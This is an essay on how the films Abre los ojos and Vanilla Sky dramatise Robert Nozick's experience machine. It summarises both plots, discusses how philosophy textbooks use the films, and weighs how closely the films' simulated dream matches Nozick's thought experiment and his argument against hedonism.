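# Vanilla Sky and Abre los ojos as films of the experience machine

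## What happens in the two films, and what is the experience machine?

*Abre los ojos* (*Open Your Eyes*) is a 1997 Spanish thriller by Alejandro Amenábar, and *Vanilla Sky* (2001) is Cameron Crowe's American remake. In both films a rich young man has bought a simulated life from a company that freezes the dead. He does not remember buying it and finds out only near the end that he has been living in it.

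The plot resembles a much-discussed thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974). In *The Experience Machine*, a short section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagined a device that gives its users any experiences they choose while they believe those experiences are real. He thought we would refuse to connect ourselves to it for life, and that our refusal shows we care about more than how life feels from the inside. Some philosophy teachers now use the films to introduce the idea.

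### The story in the order it happens

Neither film tells its story in order. The hero recounts most of it from a prison cell, to a psychologist, and the cell itself turns out to belong to the simulation. The two casts line up almost one to one:

| | *Abre los ojos* | *Vanilla Sky* |
|---|---|---|
| The hero | César, in Madrid | David Aames, in New York |
| The woman he falls for | Sofía | Sofia |
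| The woman who crashes the car | Nuria | Julie |
| The best friend | Pelayo | Brian |
| The psychologist | Antonio | McCabe |
| The man who explains everything | Duvernois, head of the company | Edmund Ventura, "Tech Support" |
| What he tells the hero about the date | It is 2145 | 150 years have passed |
| The company's name for the simulation | "Artificial perception" | "Lucid dream" |
| The last image | A black screen | An opening eye |

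César lives on money inherited from his parents, and David on the publishing company his father left him. Both treat women and friends carelessly. Each meets Sofía, his best friend's guest, at his own birthday party and spends the night at her apartment, mostly talking. In the morning, a woman he has been sleeping with but has lost interest in offers him a lift, then deliberately drives off the road. The crash kills her and leaves him with a face that surgeons cannot repair.

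He starts wearing a mask. One night he goes to a club with Sofía and the friend, gets drunk, parts from them badly and passes out on the pavement outside. Reactor's *Open Your Eyes* (2024), an essay on the Spanish film, says that Sofía is uneasy with César that night because she barely knows him, and that the great lost romance is in his head.

The final scenes reveal what really happens next. Each man wakes alone on the pavement. César sinks into depression. David wins a fight with his board for control of his company, with help from his father's old friend, but he never sees Sofia again. He shuts himself away for months with constant headaches. Each man then signs a contract with the company Life Extension and kills himself with an overdose. Life Extension freezes his body.

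The dream, the simulated life that Life Extension sells, starts on the pavement, but this time Sofía is there when he wakes. She takes him back, they become a couple, and the surgeons who had given up on his face find a way to restore it. For a while he is happy. Then a stranger in a bar tells him that this world obeys him, and as proof the whole room falls silent at the hero's command. Sofía turns into the dead woman, and her photographs change to match. He attacks the woman, thinking she is an impostor, and the police tell him that he has beaten Sofía. When the change happens again, he smothers her.

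That is how he ends up in prison, masked again, talking to a psychologist. He remembers the name Life Extension under questioning, and the two of them visit its offices under guard. An employee explains the product, and the prisoner realizes that he is a client.

The stranger from the bar meets the hero, takes him up to the roof and explains what happened in the missing months. The company has corrected the fault, so the hero can return to the dream, with Sofía and an undamaged face. He can also choose to wake in the future, where doctors can now repair his real face. To wake, he has to jump off the building. David also learns that his money will not buy much in the world he wakes to. The psychologist begs him not to jump. Duvernois tells César that the psychologist, Sofía and Pelayo are images with no feelings, however moved they look. Both men jump, and a woman's voice tells each of them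 to open his eyes.

### What Life Extension sells

The company sells cryonic storage and the dream. It freezes clients after death and keeps them until medicine can revive and cure them, and they dream while they wait. In *Vanilla Sky* the dream costs extra, as SlashFilm's *Vanilla Sky Ending Explained* notes, and the saleswoman concedes that the subconscious can cause trouble.

Film Colossus' *The Giant Explanation of Vanilla Sky* (2017) transcribes the sales film. The narrator addresses someone with a terminal illness who would rather continue their current life. The company will wipe the client's death from memory, and life will continue as "a realistic work of art, painted by you". The client will have "no memory of how it all occurred", only a sense that things got better. Technical support will visit unhappy clients.

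David forgets the morning he woke alone, the months that followed, the contract and the overdose. He remembers everything up to the pavement, including the crash, his ruined face and the quarrel at the club. The company joins the dream to his real past, at a point Tech Support calls "the splice", rather than giving him a new identity or an invented childhood. He therefore takes the dream for the next day of the same life. The memories he keeps later come back and spoil the dream.

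It is less clear who decides what happens in the dream. According to Tech Support in *Vanilla Sky*, a panel of experts follows David's every thought, but David shaped the contents himself, drawing on an album cover he had once loved and an old film that showed him what a father could be like. He also partly invented the dream's Sofia, since he had known her so briefly. According to Reactor, the company in *Abre los ojos* makes the simulated world possible but has no influence over what happens in it.

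Crowe's name for the product, "Lucid Dream," is a misnomer, because a lucid dreamer knows that he is dreaming and David has paid not to know. Amenábar's term, "artificial perception," is more accurate.

### Whether to believe Tech Support

Crowe told Paul Fischer, in *Cameron Crowe for “Vanilla Sky”*, that he wanted "a dialogue between the two movies". The films differ most in their endings. *Abre los ojos* ends on a black screen, so viewers can't be sure that César wakes. In *Vanilla Sky*, David's eye opens, but Crowe has encouraged doubts about what he sees. He lists five readings of the film: that Tech Support is telling the truth; that the whole film is a dream (the sticker on David's car is dated February 30); that everything after the crash is a coma dream; that the film is the plot of the novel Brian is writing; and that everything after the crash is a hallucination from the drugs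 used in David's surgery. In a 2020 interview that Film Colossus quotes, Crowe said of Tech Support, "Not everything he says can be trusted."

In *Vanilla Sky*, an article on the film as a study of narcissism, Graham St. John Stott (2012) goes further and argues that Life Extension's story cannot be true. He reasons that the eye in the last shot belongs to a healthy face, whereas a client just revived from freezing would still be disfigured. He concludes that David has only slept for a night and had a bad dream. The inference is weak, because nothing in the ending rules out that doctors repaired David's face before waking him.

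Crowe's first reading is the only one in which the company, the contract and the simulation all exist, and without them there is little to compare with Nozick's machine. From here on, Tech Support's account counts as true.

### Nozick's machine

In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose the experiences in advance, and if you worry about missing something good, you can pick from a large library that businesses have compiled by studying other people's lives. Once inside, you do not know you are in a tank and think it is all really happening.

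In 1974, Nozick asks whether you would plug in "for life". Each program lasts two years, and you then spend ten minutes or ten hours outside the tank choosing the next. Summaries sometimes get this wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, for example, describes users of the 1974 machine as plugging in for two years, and only users of the later version as plugging in for life.

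Several of Nozick's stipulations block easy excuses for refusing to plug in. Other people can do so too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them. Nozick sets aside the question of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in. You may feel some distress just before connecting, but he asks what a few moments of distress are compared with a lifetime of bliss.

Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989) and tightened the description. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy now provide it. The breaks every two years are gone, and he states outright that you will not remember having plugged in. You can have the experience of loving someone and being loved in return, and a random device can add surprises if you want them. He asks whether life on the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best. He sets aside whether anyone could build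 it, whether you can know that you are not already in one, whether the experiences inside would amount to a real world of their own, and whether the machine beats a life of torture.

### Why refuse?

In 1974, Nozick gave three reasons not to plug in. First, we want to do certain things, not merely experience doing them, and often we want the experience only because we first want to do the thing. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has floated in the tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind, and Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines us to a world that people have made, which prevents contact with any deeper reality. He thinks this explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs: some regard them as small experience machines, and others as a route to that deeper reality.

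He then tests these reasons by imagining machines that would supply what the first one lacks. Since we may want to be a certain way, he imagines a transformation machine that could turn you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, so long as you remained yourself. Surely, he says, you would not use it and then climb into the tank, so something must matter besides our experiences and what we are like. Perhaps we also want to make a difference to the world, so he imagines a result machine that produces any result in the world that you would have produced. Nozick finds this disturbing too, and what disturbs him most about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us". He tentatively concludes that we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality, and that no machine can do this for us.

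The 1989 text adds a case with no machine in it. A man is proud of his art, happy in his marriage and fond of his children. He never finds out that the critics only pretend to admire his work, his partner is having affairs and his children detest him. Nozick says few of us would wish such a life on our own children, however good it felt. He also considers a machine that gives everyone you care about matching parts of the same illusion. He thinks this would be less objectionable, but still objectionable. He does not object to short visits to the machine, since they might teach you something or give harmless pleasure.

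### The argument against hedonism

Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes for the person living it. Nozick counts as a pleasure any feeling we want at least partly for the way it feels. Hedonism is one of the mental state theories, which hold that only how experiences feel from the inside makes a life better or worse for the person living it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mental state theorist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize improves your life, but only because of its effect on your state of mind. On such a theory, you would be exactly as well off if you falsely believed you had won and felt just the same. Some mental state theories are not hedonist, such as the view that your life goes well to the extent that you believe you are getting what you want.

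The argument runs as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, nothing except pleasure and pain determines how well a life goes for the person living it.
2. A life on the experience machine could contain at least as much pleasure, and as little pain, as any life outside it.
3. So if hedonism is true, a life on the machine would be the best life for the person living it, or would tie for best.
4. Yet most of us would not plug in for life, even with all of Nozick's stipulations in force.
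5. The best explanation of our refusal is that a life on the machine lacks something, other than pleasure, that makes a life go better for the person living it.
6. So hedonism is false.

If "how experiences feel from the inside" replaces pleasure and pain throughout, the same steps tell against every mental state theory.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. A cruder version omits it and infers that reality is valuable from the fact that most people value it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this version as invalid because what people value does not settle what is worth valuing. Most people value wealth, for example, but someone indifferent to it is not necessarily making a mistake. An appeal to the best explanation avoids this problem, but hedonists can still offer a better explanation. Survey researchers have since proposed several, including that we simply prefer whatever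 life we think we already have.

In 1989 Nozick wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He denied that the machine is defective merely because it fails to give us something we happen to want. In the 1974 passage he left open the question of what matters besides experience, and he ended with a warning about animals. Until we can answer that question and show that the answer does not apply to animals too, he argued, we cannot assume that their feelings are all that limits what we may do to them.

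## How do philosophy teachers and popular philosophy books use the films?

Textbooks and essays that discuss *Vanilla Sky* or *Abre los ojos* tend to use them to teach skepticism about the external world, the view that we cannot know whether the world our senses show us is real. Teachers may well mention Nozick when they show the films, but published material that links either film to him by name seems rare. Writers who want a film to illustrate the experience machine have more often picked *The Matrix* or *Total Recall*.

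### *Vanilla Sky* in textbooks

The clearest case is Mary Litch's *Philosophy Through Film* (2002), an introductory philosophy textbook that pairs each topic with one or more "focus films". Litch taught skepticism through *Total Recall* and *The Matrix* in the first edition, then replaced *Total Recall* with *Vanilla Sky* in the second (2010).

Litch's chapter starts from our ordinary assumption that the senses show us a world that exists independently of our minds. She asks what justifies this assumption and whether we can know that there is an external world at all. She advises students to read the opening sections, watch both films, and then read the rest. She thinks the two films contain the standard arguments for skepticism, along with hints of how modern philosophers have reacted to them. Patrick Samuel (2013) carries this approach over to a film essay in *Deconstructing Cinema*, where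 he opens his piece on *Vanilla Sky* with Litch's questions and ends it with Descartes' point that we can doubt the external world but not our own minds.

*Vanilla Sky* did not last long in the textbook *Philosophy through Film*. Litch and Amy Karofsky added *Inception* in the third edition, and their list of films examined in depth does not include *Vanilla Sky*. The film is also missing from the 2021 edition, while *The Matrix* has stayed throughout.

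Susan Schneider's anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2016) lists *Vanilla Sky* and nine other works as companions to a group of readings headed "Could I Be in a 'Matrix' or Computer Simulation?" The readings include Plato's cave, an extract from Descartes, Nick Bostrom on whether we are living in a computer simulation, and David Chalmers on the metaphysics of *The Matrix*. Nothing by Nozick appears in the contents. The anthology also has a part on ethical and political issues, but its list of related works doesn't include *Vanilla Sky*. These lists show where Schneider thought the film belonged, but they are weak evidence of how teachers use it in class.

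Neither film is an obvious favorite among philosophers, either. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Philosophers' Science Fiction / Speculative Fiction Recommendations* (2016) collected ten suggestions from each of 48 professional philosophers. Five of them named work by Christopher Nolan, the director of *Inception*, four named work by Paul Verhoeven, who made the 1990 *Total Recall*, and three named work by the makers of *The Matrix*. Neither Crowe nor Amenábar is among the directors with three or more recommendations.

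### Descartes' dream argument

*Abre los ojos* gets a philosophical essay of its own from James Mooney (2012), in *Epistemology: Dreams and Demons*, who reads it alongside René Descartes. In the *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes set out to discover which of his beliefs he could be certain of. His dream argument goes roughly like this:

1. I should treat as false any belief that I can doubt, however slightly.
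2. I need not examine my beliefs one at a time, because if a foundation gives way, everything built on it falls. The senses are one of these foundations.
3. In dreams I have often been convinced that I was awake, sitting by the fire for instance, when I was in bed.
4. No feature of an experience marks it for certain as a waking one.
5. So I can never know, of any particular experience, that it is not a dream, and I should set aside whatever I have learned through the senses.

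Mooney asks whether Amenábar's story, and the nature of film itself, can add anything to our understanding of these ideas. He does not want the film merely to convey them.

Film seems well suited to step 4. When César wakes on the pavement with Sofía beside him, the audience has just watched the quarrel at the club and takes this for the next morning. The dream looks like the rest of the film, so viewers make César's mistake for the same reason he does. Crowe leaves a sign at this point in *Vanilla Sky*. Holly Baumgartner, in *Drifting Between*, observes that the sky on the morning of the splice is the sky of a Monet painting that David inherited from his mother. Neither David nor a first-time viewer has any reason to treat it as a sign.

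The philosopher Jiří Beňovský (2025) uses *Vanilla Sky* in much the same way in his popular book *Philo Fiction*, a Czech reworking of a book he first published in French. He opens by asking what Tom Cruise and Descartes have in common, and answers that both have seriously considered the hypothesis that their life is only a dream. He also names *Abre los ojos* and *The Matrix*, and tells readers not to bother working out who stole the idea from whom, since Descartes had it first.

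Beňovský also explains why Descartes needed more than dreams to doubt everything. We put our dreams together from things we have met while awake, so even a dreamer's images correspond to some reality outside the dream. Descartes therefore imagined a powerful demon who makes all our perceptions false. Beňovský remarks that Cruise's character is in the dreamer's position, and Baumgartner's inventory of the dream supports this. In the dream, Sofia's expressions and clothes recall the *Jules and Jim* poster in David's bedroom, and the psychologist is modeled on Gregory Peck's Atticus Finch in *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

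This makes *Vanilla Sky* a fairly mild skeptical story. David is wrong about where he is and what year it is, but his memories are accurate up to the moment he passes out on the pavement. A thorough skeptic wants to cast doubt on those memories too. *The Matrix*, whose hero has spent his whole life in a pod, comes closer to that kind of skepticism. Beňovský discusses it in his next chapter, on the possibility that you are a brain in a vat.

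Beňovský offers a suggestion of Bertrand Russell's as a reply to Descartes. Russell accepts that we cannot prove that life isn't a dream, but says that nothing indicates that it is. The hypothesis that we have bodies and hands is also simpler than the hypothesis of a deceiving demon, so we have more reason to believe it. Beňovský says he is not much reassured, because Russell admits that perhaps nothing he sees is real.

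The film partly supports that unease. Once a roomful of people has fallen silent at his command and Sofia's photographs have changed, David has plenty of reason to think something is wrong with his world, and Russell's test gives the right result. Earlier, while he and Sofia were happy, he would have concluded from the same test that his life was real, which was reasonable given his evidence but false.

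Beňovský wonders only at the end of the chapter whether truth is what we really care about. He raises the point by quoting a character in *The Matrix* who has decided that ignorance is bliss. He cuts his earlier summary of *Vanilla Sky* short to avoid spoiling the film, so he leaves out the rooftop scene, where David faces the same issue. A separate chapter, two further on, is titled "A machine for making happiness".

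### Other scholarly readings

Critics have also found different things in the films. Freda Wynn (2006), in *Alternative Realities/The Multiverse*, a master's thesis at Georgia State University, treats *Vanilla Sky* as one of a wave of films that express a collective fear of no longer being able to tell what is real. She looks for their philosophical background in existentialism, postmodernism and the theory of the simulacrum, an image that no longer refers to any reality. Carmen Rivero, in an article also titled *Abre los ojos*, compares Amenábar's film with Calderón's seventeenth-century play *Life Is a Dream*, in which an imprisoned prince spends a day at court and his jailer then tells him he dreamed it. She concludes that Amenábar almost reverses Calderón's view of dream and reality, and of human freedom. Stott bases his diagnosis of narcissism on a contrast between the heroes César,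 who kills in confusion and terror, and David, who kills because he cannot bear another person's demands on him.

Baumgartner writes about weariness, which the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas understood as a refusal to take up the effort of existing. David is tired of everyone, above all himself, and he signs a contract that both ends and prolongs his existence. She regards waking as a choice to face oneself and other people, which brings her closer to Nozick's concerns than most writers on the film come. But she also thinks that David becomes a better man in the dream through Sofia, in whose face he meets what Levinas calls the Other. This is hard to accept, because the Sofia in the dream is partly David's own invention.

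### The films that writers pair with Nozick

*The Matrix* is a common choice for teaching the experience machine itself. *The Matrix & The Experience Machine* is an hour-long lesson plan for high school students and older from PLATO, an American organization that promotes philosophy in schools. The class watches a clip in which Cypher, a member of the human resistance, agrees to inform on his comrades. In return, he will go back into the Matrix, the simulation in which machines keep most of humanity, and forget everything he knows about it. The students then get Nozick's description of the machine and take five minutes to write notes. They discuss whether they would plug in for life, whether it matters that they would only seem to be doing things, and whether it is better to live happily in the Matrix than miserably outside it.

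The final discussion point is instead about how we know that we are not already in an experience machine, a question Nozick expressly set aside in 1989. PLATO classifies the whole lesson under epistemology and metaphysics, with "appearance versus reality" as its topic, although most of the discussion questions are about what makes a life good.

Christopher Grau's *Bad Dreams, Evil Demons, and the Experience Machine* (2010) compares *The Matrix* with situations that Descartes and more recent philosophers imagined. The essay appeared in a magazine from Johns Hopkins University's Center for Talented Youth and is also in a 2005 collection that Grau edited. The University of Newcastle in Australia recommends it alongside Descartes' First Meditation in a database of films for philosophy teaching, which describes *The Matrix* as a dramatization of Descartes' worry that we might be dreaming or systematically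 deluded. Students therefore meet Nozick's machine alongside skepticism, even though entering the machine is a choice and only Cypher asks to be in the Matrix.

In his *Philosophy Now* article *Total Recall*, Antony Tomlinson (2013) treats Descartes' demon and Nozick's experience machine as separate topics, using *The Matrix* for the first and the film *Total Recall* for the second. In the film, Douglas Quaid goes to Rekall, a company that promises customers any experience they like and says they will take it for reality. In the 2012 remake, Quaid wants to play the piano, to be braver, and to be free of an oppressive government. For each wish, Tomlinson supposes that Rekall offers the feeling of having it fulfilled, and asks whether that is what the customer wanted. A hedonist has to say yes. Tomlinson says no, arguing that most of us would rather be heroes who think we are failures than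 the reverse.

He prefers Verhoeven's 1990 version for teaching because its fantasy is exciting enough to tempt someone, while the remake's adventures are so grueling that he cannot see why anyone would order them. He has a point, since refusing a machine that nobody would enjoy doesn't show whether we value anything besides enjoyment. But the 1990 film has a weakness too. As Stott describes it, Quaid wants to buy false memories of a vacation on Mars, and a viewer could happily book a trip like that and still agree with Nozick that we shouldn't plug in for life.

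Some writers compare the experience machine with films that have little to do with either of these. The New Statesman (2025) introduced it as a less sexual version of the Orgasmatron, the pleasure device in Woody Allen's comedy *Sleeper*. In Japan, Ogasawara's *The Experience Machine and Three Virtual Worlds* compared it with *The Matrix*, *The Truman Show* and *Inception*, concentrating on what the characters in each film choose. Ogasawara accepts the objection that most fiction can only be a bad thought experiment, because a thought experiment isolates one issue from everything irrelevant to it, and a film's complexity and ambiguity ruin that isolation. Ogasawara responds by treating the thought experiment, in turn, as a bad piece of fiction, which we can put back into a wider story to find out what else we should have been asking.

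### Knowing and choosing

Most of these uses raise the skeptic's question about knowledge, which is whether you could know that you are in a simulation. Nozick's question is about value, since he asks whether you would choose a simulation, knowing the facts. Answering one question leaves the other open. If someone proved that none of us is dreaming, you would still have to decide whether to plug in, and a person who would refuse the machine has no better evidence than anyone else that she isn't in one now.

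Ignorance also plays a different part in the two cases. It is the whole problem for Descartes, but Nozick's user is ignorant only inside the tank and knows exactly what the machine does when choosing whether to enter.

For most of each film, the hero is in Descartes' position, unable to tell dreams from reality. In *Vanilla Sky*, the psychologist asks David whether he can tell the difference, and David replies that he doesn't know what is real. The audience doesn't know either. David made an informed choice when he signed with Life Extension, but he has forgotten it, and viewers learn about it only when he does. He doesn't know enough to make another until the rooftop scene.

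This and the greater fame of *The Matrix* probably explain much of the pattern. Cypher makes his bargain over a steak he knows does not exist, in a scene that a teacher can show in a few minutes. Quaid walks into Rekall before his adventures begin. The equivalent in *Vanilla Sky* is the ending, which gives away the plot and makes little sense without the two hours before it.

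## How closely does the films' dream match Nozick's machine?

The dream that Life Extension sells is more like Nozick's machine than the simulation in *The Matrix* is. César and David ask for the dream and shape what it contains, then forget that they asked and take it for real life.

| | Nozick's machine | The films' dream | The Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people enter | By informed choice | By signing a contract | Machines put them there |
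| What they experience | Whatever they selected beforehand | A better life, which responds to what they do | A simulated late twentieth century |
| What they remember of entering | Nothing | Nothing, until the end | There is nothing to remember |
| Whether it seems real | Yes | Yes, until it goes wrong | Yes, to most people |
| Who else is inside | Nobody | Nobody, according to Duvernois | Most of humanity |
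| The life they leave behind | Not a life of torture | Lonely and depressed | None |
| Their bodies | Alive, in a tank | Frozen | Alive, in pods |
| Who runs it | Neuropsychologists (1974) or trustworthy aliens (1989) | A company | Machines that use people for energy |
| How well it works | Perfectly | It turns into a nightmare | Well enough for most people |

### Choosing and forgetting

In *The Experience Machine*, the game researcher Stefano Gualeni (2016) divides films about simulation by whether the hero chooses to enter. Quaid does in *Total Recall*, while Neo in *The Matrix* has been in the simulation for as long as he has been conscious. Gualeni thinks Nozick's case awkwardly combines the two, because you have to encounter the machine as an object to decide about it and then lose all awareness of it. He says this takes a second device, a "memory suppressor", which Nozick never mentions.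 Life Extension provides one, so César and David choose to enter the simulation, as Quaid does, but are then as unaware of it as Neo.

*The Matrix* also has a political side that Nozick's case lacks, since the machines have defeated humanity in a war and enslaved the survivors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes the film a poor guide to Nozick's case, because it brings in a wish not to be exploited. A viewer might want to escape the Matrix but still happily enter a simulation run by someone friendlier. The objection doesn't apply to *Abre los ojos* or *Vanilla Sky*, because nobody has enslaved César or David.

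Ogasawara compares the Matrix with the machine on four points: the state of the body, contact with other people, ignorance of one's situation, and whether someone has programmed the experiences in advance. The Matrix matches the machine on the body and on ignorance. It differs on the other two, because its inhabitants really meet one another and their choices affect what happens. On contact, the films' dream is closer to the machine than the Matrix is, because the client is alone in it.

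The dream is less like Nozick's machine in how it is programmed. Nozick suggested in 1989 that a person on the machine would not make any real choices, however free they might feel, and the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, describes life on it as a playback of experiences that other people had. David's dream is more open. The sales film promises that he will paint his life "minute to minute", and he certainly didn't request the scene in which he smothers Sofia. Ben Bramble (2016), in a survey article also titled *The Experience Machine*, describes a similarly open machine, which improves the options you seem to have and lets you choose among them. It is probably easier to accept than Nozick's, because one of his complaints was that machines would live our lives for us.

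### Despair, death and a sales pitch

When David signs his contract, he has been alone for months, with headaches he can no longer stand. Nozick excluded extremely dire alternatives to the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests imagining someone whose life contains an average amount of pleasure, since a person with chronic depression or pain could reasonably want to plug in. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, notes that Nozick never explicitly stipulates an average life, and assumes that most of Nozick's readers have one anyway. David does not have one, and his misery makes the dream look better than it would to most of us. A viewer can therefore approve of his decision without being a hedonist, just as one can approve of morphine for a patient in agony.

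Death also makes the dream more attractive. The sales film is aimed at customers with a terminal illness. Once such a customer has died and the company has frozen the body, the alternative to dreaming is to experience nothing. The dream costs money but doesn't use up any waking life, so someone who would never enter Nozick's tank might still buy it. This reasoning fits the two heroes less well, because César and David aren't dying and kill themselves by overdose to enter the dream. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide", but their suicides are literal, and a viewer who recoils may be reacting to the overdose rather than the dream.

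The company, Life Extension, pushes viewers the other way because, unlike Nozick's trustworthy aliens, it has a product to sell and a reason to oversell it. Film Colossus notes that on the roof, Tech Support introduces himself as an employee of "Oasis Project, formerly Life Extension", so the firm has changed its name during the 150 years David has trusted it with his mind.

David also leaves people behind in *Vanilla Sky*. Nozick tried to remove this worry by stipulating that everyone can plug in. Brian holds a three-day memorial for David, and Sofia never fully recovers. Even under Nozick's stipulation, people find it hard to ignore those they would leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one of Weijers's subjects, who had "responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in a 2018 study by Löhr who could not ignore "my husband and son". These are moral reasons, and they don't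 bear on how good the machine would be for the person who plugs in. Sofia's grief may show that David treated her badly, but he could still have chosen well for himself.

### The malfunction

A careful viewer could allow for all of this, but the malfunction is much harder to set aside because it makes up most of what we see of the dream. Nozick asks whether a perfect simulation would be enough for us. A dream in which your lover turns into the woman who tried to kill you, and you end up in prison for murder, is worse than an ordinary life even by a hedonist's standards.

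Even a small risk of such a dream could justify refusing. Suppose that a lifetime in a perfect dream scores 100 for pleasure, an ordinary life 60, and a lifetime of nightmare −100. If the chance of a nightmare is *p*, the dream's expected score is 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 100 − 200*p*, which is below 60 when *p* exceeds 0.2. With these numbers, even a hedonist who doesn't care about reality should refuse the dream if they think it has more than a one-in-five chance of becoming a nightmare.

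Bramble discusses the worry that the machine will break down as a "reasonable fear of catastrophe". To get around it, he suggests asking whether it would be best for someone to have plugged in, given that the machine never in fact breaks down, rather than whether you would plug in. He reports that most people still answer no. Viewers can't ask this about David, because his dream did break down. They could ask it about the happy weeks before the trouble starts, but on a first viewing they think those weeks are real, and they learn that he was dreaming only after the dream has gone bad.

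The reason the dream fails makes it an even weaker match for Nozick's machine. César's memories of his disfigurement disrupt the program, and Film Colossus attributes David's nightmare to guilt and shame about Julie that he has never worked through. It concludes that David can find peace only in the real world, through hard work. That may be a sensible lesson to take from the film, but it is an argument about how to become happy, and a hedonist could accept all of it.

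People who read that the machine works perfectly often don't believe it. Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused to plug in showed imaginative resistance, meaning that they rejected something the scenario stipulates, for instance by worrying that the machine would break. Another 10% added features that the scenario doesn't contain, which Weijers calls overactive imagination. Löhr counted the two failures together and found them in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

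These figures depend on how the researchers classified people's reasons. Weijers counted the complaint that the machine seems "scary or unnatural" as overactive imagination. The encyclopedia considers this unfair, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Weijers also allows that the reasons people give may not be what moved them. Still, if a third or more of those who refuse a machine described as perfect do so because they don't accept that description, a film like *Vanilla Sky*, in which the machine fails, would encourage them to misread Nozick's machine as one that might break down.

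### Is it still David in the dream?

The machine is good for you only if you survive being connected to it, and some philosophers have wondered whether you could survive the loss of memory it requires. Bramble considers the possibility that erasing the memory of plugging in would end one consciousness and replace it with another. Hedonists could then refuse the machine because it would kill them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as Bramble's own view, but he goes on to object that if someone connected you while you slept, there would be no memory of plugging in to erase, yet being connected would still not seem best for you.

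Belshaw's version of the worry, which the encyclopedia also reports, is harder to answer. Nozick's machine is supposed to make extraordinary experiences feel real. "You are, as you know, nothing special," Belshaw writes, so you would find it odd if you suddenly seemed to be running up mountains or rivaling Proust. The machine would have to change far more than one memory to stop you noticing, and the person having the experiences might then no longer be you.

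Life Extension mostly avoids this problem because its clients are already special. David is rich and used to being handsome and adored, so a forgiving girlfriend and a surgical breakthrough don't strike him as absurd. The company needs to erase only his last few months, but it leaves his memories of the crash, and they ruin the dream. Erasing more might have made the dream happier, but with a greater risk that the dreamer would no longer be David.

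According to the encyclopedia, Nozick's case implicitly stipulates survival, so doubts about identity are just more imaginative resistance. This reply is fair if the question is whether pleasure is all that matters, but it leaves open whether any real process could satisfy both of Belshaw's requirements, which a client of Life Extension would want to know before signing up.

### Loving someone who feels nothing

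In *Abre los ojos*, Duvernois says that the people in the dream feel nothing. If he is right, nobody in the dream loves César back, and it isn't obvious what difference this makes to him. *Vanilla Sky* has a parallel moment, when McCabe, the psychologist, can't remember his own daughters' names.

Whether the companions in the dream are conscious could make a difference to César's pleasure. Bramble suggests that the pleasures of love and friendship may depend on subtleties of expression and gesture that an artificial companion could not produce without being conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this contradicts the thought experiment, because Nozick stipulated in 1989 that the machine gives you the experience of being loved in return. The imitation in *Abre los ojos* is good enough that César notices nothing missing in Sofía while the dream is going well, and he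 worries about what will happen to his friends even after Duvernois has explained what they are.

So if César's dream lacks anything, it must be something other than a feeling. Nozick's deceived husband and father enjoys his family's love because he believes in it, and he wants that love to be real. César wants the same from Sofía. A hedonist has to say that César loses nothing as long as he never finds out.

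One possible defense of the dream is that virtual events are real in their own way. Ogasawara reports such an argument from David Chalmers, who holds that people in virtual reality really do things, so two users who seem to be having a conversation are having one. That works well for the Matrix, where the other speaker is usually a person, but it doesn't help César.

Gualeni imagines a user who programs a life as a celebrated physicist. No other conscious person sees the work, and the discoveries add nothing to science, because the machine can only simulate physics that its builders already understand. He expects most of us would decline such a life. David's love for Sofia has the same two defects. The Sofia in his dream isn't aware of him, and because he and the company built her from one evening together and some old films, he can spend years with her without learning anything about the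 woman he met at his party.

### Turning the plot into Nozick's case

One way to see how far *Vanilla Sky* is from the thought experiment is to rewrite it until the two coincide.

1. Leave out the crash. David is now about as happy as most people, with a job, a friend and a girlfriend. The mask disappears, and so does his reason for wanting another life.
2. Keep him alive. At 33 he climbs into a tank instead of taking an overdose, which means giving up all the waking years he would otherwise have had. There is no freezing and no distant future.
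3. Replace Life Extension with trustworthy aliens who charge nothing and make Brian and Sofia the same offer. This removes the sales film, Tech Support and the memorial.
4. Let the dream work until he dies. Sofia never turns into Julie, so there is no killing, no prison and no psychologist. David never finds out that he is dreaming, so he never goes up to the roof.
5. Tell the audience all this before he decides, which gets rid of the twist.

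The remaining story is about a fairly contented man who hears an offer, thinks it over, accepts, and is blissfully happy for fifty years. Hardly anyone would pay to see this film, but those who did could ask whether he chose the best life for himself, with very little to distract them.

Some philosophers, including Roger Crisp and Lin, also drop the decision. They ask us to compare two lives that feel exactly the same throughout, one lived in reality and the other on the machine. A film can't usefully show this comparison. If the camera showed only what David experiences, both versions would consist of the same shots, and viewers would need a caption to tell them apart.

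According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of us think a real life is better than a machine life that feels identical. In a 2017 survey by Rowland, more than 90% of subjects preferred the real life for a stranger, but they couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which badly weakens the result. Bramble thinks this comparison makes Nozick's objection weaker, because he finds it much easier to believe that the two lives are equally good than that someone halfway through a life would do best to plug in.

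### Can a story be a thought experiment?

The rewriting exercise supports the objection, which Ogasawara takes from Takada (2017), that stories make bad thought experiments. A viewer would remember nearly everything that the five steps removed from *Vanilla Sky*.

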